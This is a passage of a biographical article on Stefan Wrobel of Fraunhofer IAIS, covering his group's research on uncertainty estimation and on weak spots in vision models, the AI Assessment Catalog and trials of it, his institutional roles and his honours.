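| Ensemble of five networks | 0.418 | 0.515 | 0.783 | 86.8 |
| Dropout with a separate variance output | 0.420 | 0.565 | 0.823 | 44.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.412 | 0.788 | 0.923 | – |

The method is only slightly better than the ensemble in ordinary calibration. Its advantage is in the rare bad cases, where the ensemble's error margins were too narrow by a far larger factor than the method's. These cases matter most for a car that uses such margins to decide when to brake.

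The method also worked in SqueezeDet, a network that draws boxes around road users. On the KITTI street scenes, it reduced the calibration error from 0.825 to 0.433, and the boxes remained about as accurate. On blurred or noisy versions of six traffic data sets, it did better in nine of twelve comparisons. These image tests compared it only with Monte Carlo dropout, so they do not show whether its advantage over ensembles carries over to images. Sicking and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for why the margins widened on unfamiliar data in the experiments.

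*A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2021) describes a closely related method, in which the full network learns the average and the sub-networks learn the spread. A single network trained this way gave results comparable to those of ensembles. The Wasserstein version appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2024.

### Weak spots in vision models

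In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) searched for whole groups of images on which a model often fails, whereas a margin of error concerns one prediction at a time. Their task is close to subgroup discovery, with the model's mistakes as the unusual property. But subgroup discovery requires a table of attributes, which photographs don't come with.

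The method therefore starts from a list of attributes that safety experts consider relevant, such as age, clothing colour or whether something hides part of the person. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, assigns these attributes to every image. SliceLine, a search program, then checks each attribute and each pair of attributes, and ranks the matching groups of images by error rate and size.

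CLIP makes mistakes, which blur the differences between groups. To correct for this, people check 60 images per attribute and estimate how often the label is right. Let e₁ be the model's error rate on images with the label "hat" and e₀ its rate on the rest, and let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of correct labels in each set. The corrected error rate for people who really wear hats is

(e₁q₀ − e₀(1 − q₁)) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

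With invented rates of 33 and 4 percent, and labels that are right in 80 and 95 percent of cases, the formula gives about 41 percent. It assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. If the denominator is close to zero, the labels are too inaccurate to support any conclusion, so the program discards the group.

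They first tried the method on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities that already have human labels. The model under test had to recognise a person in each picture and succeeded in 94.4 percent of cases. The seven weakest groups that the method found all involved hats, and the model had often classified these pictures as "artifact". They included the six groups that were weakest by the human labels. For women in hats, the error rate was 69 percent by the human labels and 38 percent by CLIP's labels alone, which the correction raised to 61. For people in hats without beards, however, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69 percent when the true rate was 51.

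Three other methods, which group images without a list of attributes, also found groups with high error rates. However, their top groups overlapped little with the true weak groups, and it was hard to tell what the images in them had in common. Unlike the attribute-based method, these methods can find a weakness that nobody thought to list.

The researchers then excluded people who appeared very small in the image and tested three pedestrian detection models. The overall rates in the table follow from the gaps the paper reports.

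| Model and images | Weakest group | Error rate in group | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k road scenes | Sharp image, person partly hidden | 22.1% | 5.7% |
| SETR, Cityscapes street scenes | Adults with dark skin | 10.5% | 1.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 railway scenes | Young people with dark skin | 100% | 64.4% |

These figures need more caution than those for CelebA because most of them can't be checked against human labels. All five of the weakest groups for BDD100k include the label "not blurry", and in the sample that people checked, CLIP was right about it only 48 percent of the time. For this attribute, the correction multiplies the observed difference by about five, so a small error in the 60-image check has a large effect. The 100 percent error rate for the railway model is probably capped, because the reported gap of 46 percentage points to the overall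 rate would put it at 110 percent.

The finding on dark skin in Cityscapes has somewhat better support, because the correction only doubles the difference there. But the label was wrong in 45 percent of the checked pictures that had it, and many Cityscapes scenes are rather grey, so poor contrast may explain part of the result. The test also included images from the Cityscapes training set, which probably makes the overall error rate lower than it would be on new streets. Gannamaneni and colleagues warn that identifying a weak group does not necessarily explain the failures. They looked only at missed pedestrians, not false alarms.

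Wrobel is the last of the paper's five authors. The other four laid the groundwork without him in a 2023 study of how CLIP labels traffic images. The safe.trAIn project on driverless regional trains funded the 2025 paper.

His other 2025 papers cover graph neural networks, the learning of a class of logical functions, and reinforcement learning for handling returned goods. As of March 2026, dblp listed no 2026 publications by him.

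## Directing Fraunhofer IAIS, national roles and honours

### The institute and its director

Fraunhofer IAIS was formed in July 2006, when the Fraunhofer Society merged two of its institutes in Sankt Augustin: the Institute for Autonomous Intelligent Systems, which Wrobel helped to direct, and the Institute for Media Communication. According to the foreword of the new institute's first annual report, *Jahresbericht 2005/2006*, the two had been working together more and more closely on the same subject from complementary sides. The merged institute has its headquarters at Birlinghoven Castle, which the Fraunhofer Society identifies as the seat of the former GMD.

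According to its first annual report, Fraunhofer IAIS had more than 200 staff. The number had grown to more than 300 by September 2022 and is about 350 in 2026. When the institute had nearly 280 employees, its budget was about 20 million euros, or roughly 71,000 euros per employee.

The 2.5 billion euros that the Fraunhofer Society reports as "contract research" includes government grants. Fraunhofer usually earns about two thirds of this money from company contracts and publicly funded projects, and the federal and state governments provide the rest as basic funding. The exact split at IAIS is not established.

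Accounts of when Wrobel became director differ because they refer to different posts. In 2002 he became director at the Institute for Autonomous Intelligent Systems, since IAIS did not exist yet. German Wikipedia, the only source for this date, lists him as executive director of IAIS since 2007. He most likely became one of its directors at the 2006 merger and took over the executive post a year later.

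Fraunhofer IAIS now has six departments. In March 2026, the management section of its website linked to the profiles of Wrobel and Dirk Hecker.

### Teuken 7B

Under Wrobel's directorship, IAIS and its partners in the OpenGPT-X project developed Teuken 7B, a language model released in November 2024. Language models generate text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next. "7B" refers to the model's seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Many language models are trained mainly on English text, but Teuken's training covered all 24 official languages of the European Union.

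Six months before the release, Wrobel told the Nordrhein-Westfälische Akademie der Wissenschaften und der Künste that his institute was developing AI for systems like ChatGPT. His own role in the technical work is unclear. The institute has since worked on another open multilingual model, OpenEuroLLM, and on TrustLLM, which focuses on Germanic languages.

### The AI Assessment Catalog

Wrobel is more directly connected with the AI Assessment Catalog, as the last of its ten authors. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) explains in about 160 pages how developers can make an AI application trustworthy and how outside assessors can check it. The German original appeared in July 2021.

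Assessors of ordinary software can read the rules that programmers wrote. A learned model may have millions of parameters that even experts find hard to interpret, so assessors have to rely on its data, test results and safeguards. The right standard also depends on the use. The catalog gives the example of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches a human one. A German standardisation roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters.

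The catalog covers six dimensions of trustworthiness, which it divides into 19 risk areas.

| Dimension | Risk areas | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 2 | The application works less well for a group that is rare in the training data |
| Autonomy and control | 2 | The application makes a decision that a person should make |
| Transparency | 4 | People cannot find out why they received a particular result |
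| Reliability | 5 | Slight noise in an image changes the output |
| Safety and security | 3 | An attacker falsifies data that the application needs |
| Data protection | 3 | Someone identifies individuals in a supposedly anonymous data set |

Every dimension except autonomy and control has a risk area for later changes. The world may change until the model no longer fits it, or a model that keeps learning while in use may develop unwanted behaviour.

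An assessment starts with a short profile of the application and a decision about which components belong to it. In a self-driving car, for example, the application includes the software that checks the pedestrian detector's output, but not the route planner. The assessor then rates the damage a failure could do on each dimension as low, medium or high. If the rating is low, the assessor does no further work on that dimension. The assessor can never rate reliability as low, because if an application's errors did not matter, random outputs would be just as good.

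For the remaining dimensions, the assessor goes through the risk areas one by one. Each requires a list of the relevant risks, an objective for reducing them to an acceptable level, and criteria for judging whether the application meets the objective, with numerical targets where possible. The developers then document their measures under four headings: the data, the AI component, the software and equipment around it, and operation. They might address image noise, for example, by training the model on noisy pictures, testing it on others, adding a second sensor and monitoring the camera in use.

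The assessor then judges whether the measures satisfy the criteria in each risk area, sums up the remaining risks in each dimension and finally weighs the dimensions against one another to reach a verdict. Dimensions can conflict. For example, publishing a model's details makes it more transparent but also easier to attack. The assessor may accept a gap if such a conflict makes it unavoidable.

Poretschkin and colleagues set no general pass marks, because a threshold that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. This makes the catalog usable for very different systems, but the result depends heavily on who chooses the targets.

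### Two trials on an art installation

In the catalog's foreword, former state minister Andreas Pinkwart mentioned successful pilot assessments with companies but gave no results. Two studies by researchers in Graz provide more detail. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) applied the catalog to RIOT, an art installation that shows a film about a riot. A webcam records the viewer's face, a program called EmoPy classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the classification determines how the film continues.

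They rated transparency and safety as low and the other four dimensions as medium, then examined only reliability and fairness, and EmoPy failed on both. It could have passed on reliability with better tests and documentation, but for fairness its developers had not defined which groups to compare. The project no longer had a development team, so nobody could fix the problems.

Autischer and colleagues found the catalog thorough, and particularly useful for separating the model from the system around it. But it was slow to work through, some questions nearly repeated others, and it gave little guidance on how to answer them. They also noted that it relies on documentation and never directly addresses the program code.

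In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the emotion recognition program for the second study so that they could improve and reassess it. The table compares their rebuilt version with the improved one. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
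| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

With four possible emotions, a model that has no idea gives each a probability of 25 percent. Its entropy is then

−4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The rebuilt original was therefore right more than half the time, but its probabilities were close to those of a blind guess. Because the documentation reported only accuracy, Autischer and colleagues concluded that a technical test can reveal problems that documents do not show.

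The conclusion is plausible, but this example supports it less well than it seems to. The rebuilt model had about 1,700 trainable parameters, while EmoPy had 15,640 according to the 2025 study, so the two may behave differently. The training method may also explain some of the low confidence, because it rewarded the model for the relative sizes of the four output numbers and ignored their overall size, which confidence usually depends on.

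Higher confidence is not necessarily better either. The improved version's average confidence was 79 percent, but it was right only 68 percent of the time. If both figures refer to the same pictures, it was overconfident by about ten percentage points. The catalog has a separate risk area for unrealistic estimates of uncertainty, the problem that Wrobel's group addressed with Wasserstein dropout.

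The fairness result depended heavily on the targets that Autischer and colleagues chose. They had set a minimum of 60 percent for overall accuracy. The improved model reached nearly 70 percent for white people, 67 percent for Asian people and 62 percent for African Americans, and they considered the largest gap, 7.85 percentage points, acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 45.6 percent. They accepted this because they could not find more training pictures and older people were not the installation's main audience, but an independent assessor might have decided differently. They added that other uses would require a solution first.

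The same three researchers wrote both studies about the same application, and in the second they assessed their own work. The studies show that the catalog can guide improvements, since the need for fairness figures led the team to add information on gender, race and age to the training data. Neither study shows whether two independent assessors would reach the same verdict.

### Limits under the EU AI Act

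A system that passes an assessment with the catalog does not necessarily comply with the EU AI Act. The German edition of the catalog came out three years before the Act took effect in August 2024, and it refers to the European Commission's draft. Poretschkin and colleagues intended the catalog to help with the technical documentation that the draft required, and said it covered four of the points on the draft's list and part of a fifth.

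The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes, and classes the uses it permits as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must complete a formal conformity assessment. Authorities presume that a system meeting official European standards, called harmonised standards, satisfies the corresponding parts of the law. The catalog is not such a standard, and European standards bodies had not finished the official ones when the second study appeared in January 2026.

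The Act also requires things that examining the application alone cannot provide, such as a company quality management system and monitoring after the product goes on sale. Autischer and colleagues therefore recommend using the catalog to prepare for the formal procedure.

### National roles

Wrobel is also the spokesman of the Fraunhofer Big Data and AI Alliance (Fraunhofer-Allianz Big Data und KI). Fraunhofer alliances group institutes in related fields and give companies a common point of contact. This one lists IAIS alongside institutes for image analysis, software engineering and innovation research. A spokesman represents the alliance publicly, but it is unclear what powers Wrobel has over the member institutes.

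The Lamarr Institute, which Wrobel co-directs, grew out of the machine learning research centre ML2R. In July 2019, ML2R (2019) named him as one of its two speakers. By September 2022, the Lamarr Institute had permanent status under Germany's national AI strategy.

Within Fraunhofer, he directs a research centre for machine learning and is deputy chairman of the ICT Group, an alliance of institutes working on information and communication technology. In the German Informatics Society (GI), he is the spokesperson for the special interest group on knowledge discovery, data mining and machine learning. According to Fraunhofer IAIS, he has also worked for the society's journal *Künstliche Intelligenz* and is a founding member of the International Machine Learning Society.

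The table gives the latest confirmation of each role. The dated sources are the institute's September 2022 press release and the academy's May 2024 brochure. The last column shows when an undated web page of one of the organisations involved still listed the role.

| Role | Latest dated source | Still online in |
|---|---|---|
| Director of Fraunhofer IAIS | May 2024 | March 2026 |
| Spokesman of the Big Data and AI Alliance | September 2022 | August 2026 |
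| Director of the Fraunhofer machine learning centre | September 2022 | August 2026 |
| Deputy chairman of the Fraunhofer ICT Group | September 2022 | August 2026 |
| Speaker of the GI special interest group | September 2022 | August 2026 |
| Co-director of the Lamarr Institute | May 2024 | August 2026 |
| Managing director of b-it | May 2024 | May 2026 |
| Head of the department for information systems and AI, Bonn computer science institute | – | May 2026 |

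The August 2026 entries come from his profile at the Lamarr Institute. The profile is good evidence for his post there but much weaker evidence for his other roles, because its wording is almost the same as in the 2022 press release and may be out of date. The Alliance's own website is a better source for his role there, and it listed him as spokesman in November 2025. The May 2026 entries come from the University of Bonn.

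He very probably still directs IAIS in December 2026, though the latest confirmation is nine months old. He probably still speaks for the Alliance too, but this is less certain.

### Honours

In 2019 the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) named Wrobel one of the ten most influential minds in German AI history. The choice was part of a project, funded by the federal research ministry, to mark the society's fiftieth anniversary. According to the GI's *#KI50 Project* (2019), a jury of 18 AI experts met in Berlin in mid-May and deliberated for almost seven hours. The Fraunhofer ICT Group adds that the jury chose from more than 80 people nominated during a three-week open call. Only living people were eligible, so the list is not a ranking of everyone who shaped the field in Germany.

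Only two of the ten, Wrobel and Bernhard Schölkopf, are listed with machine learning as their field. The list also includes Wolfgang Wahlster, whom the Mathematics Genealogy Project names as Wrobel's second doctoral adviser, and Bernhard Nebel, whose work on belief change Wrobel had drawn on in 1993. The jury also chose ten important technologies, including RapidMiner, a data mining program from the Dortmund chair of Wrobel's first adviser, Katharina Morik.

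ML2R reported that the jury selected Wrobel as an expert in machine learning, a description of his field rather than of a particular achievement. The ceremony took place in February 2020 at a reception that the GI held jointly with the Fraunhofer ICT Group. Wrobel was the group's deputy chairman by 2022, but it is not established whether he already held that post at the time of the ceremony.

The GI named Wrobel one of three new Fellows in September 2022. According to Fraunhofer IAIS, the jury cited his early work on machine learning and the many industrial applications of his theoretical research. He was publishing on machine learning in 1987. The telecommunications rules he revised with Alcatel and the data mining software that Dialogis sold are consistent with the second reason, but the press release doesn't list any applications, so it is hard to judge how many there were. The GI also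 uses the title to reward service to the society, and Wrobel had helped with many of its conferences, so the fellowship is partly an organisation's recognition of one of its own active members.

In 2024 the state academy of North Rhine-Westphalia admitted him as a full member of its class for engineering and economics. He was one of ten new members that year. The academy's brochure describes him as a leading researcher in AI but gives no formal reason for his election.

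### Views on AI

In 2006 Wrobel wrote an essay titled "Intelligenz ist Lernen" (intelligence is learning). Learning was still his main interest in 2024, when he told the Nordrhein-Westfälische Akademie der Wissenschaften und der Künste that one of the most exciting questions of the coming years would be how machines can learn more effectively.

He is optimistic about the effects of AI. In the interview, he gave the example of software from his institute that saves doctors time by reading hospital patient records and assigning diagnosis codes. He saw great opportunities in such automation and wanted it to improve life for everyone, "nicht nur den Menschen in den privilegierten Ländern" (not only people in privileged countries). When he became a GI Fellow, he had similarly spoken of a digital society that is both efficient and humane.

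Neither statement discusses what could go wrong. The interview was short and mainly about his life and work, so the omission does not mean he thinks the risks are small. The AI Assessment Catalog, which he wrote with nine others, opens with examples of unfair decisions on loans and job applications, and of self-driving cars that fail to detect pedestrians because of image noise.
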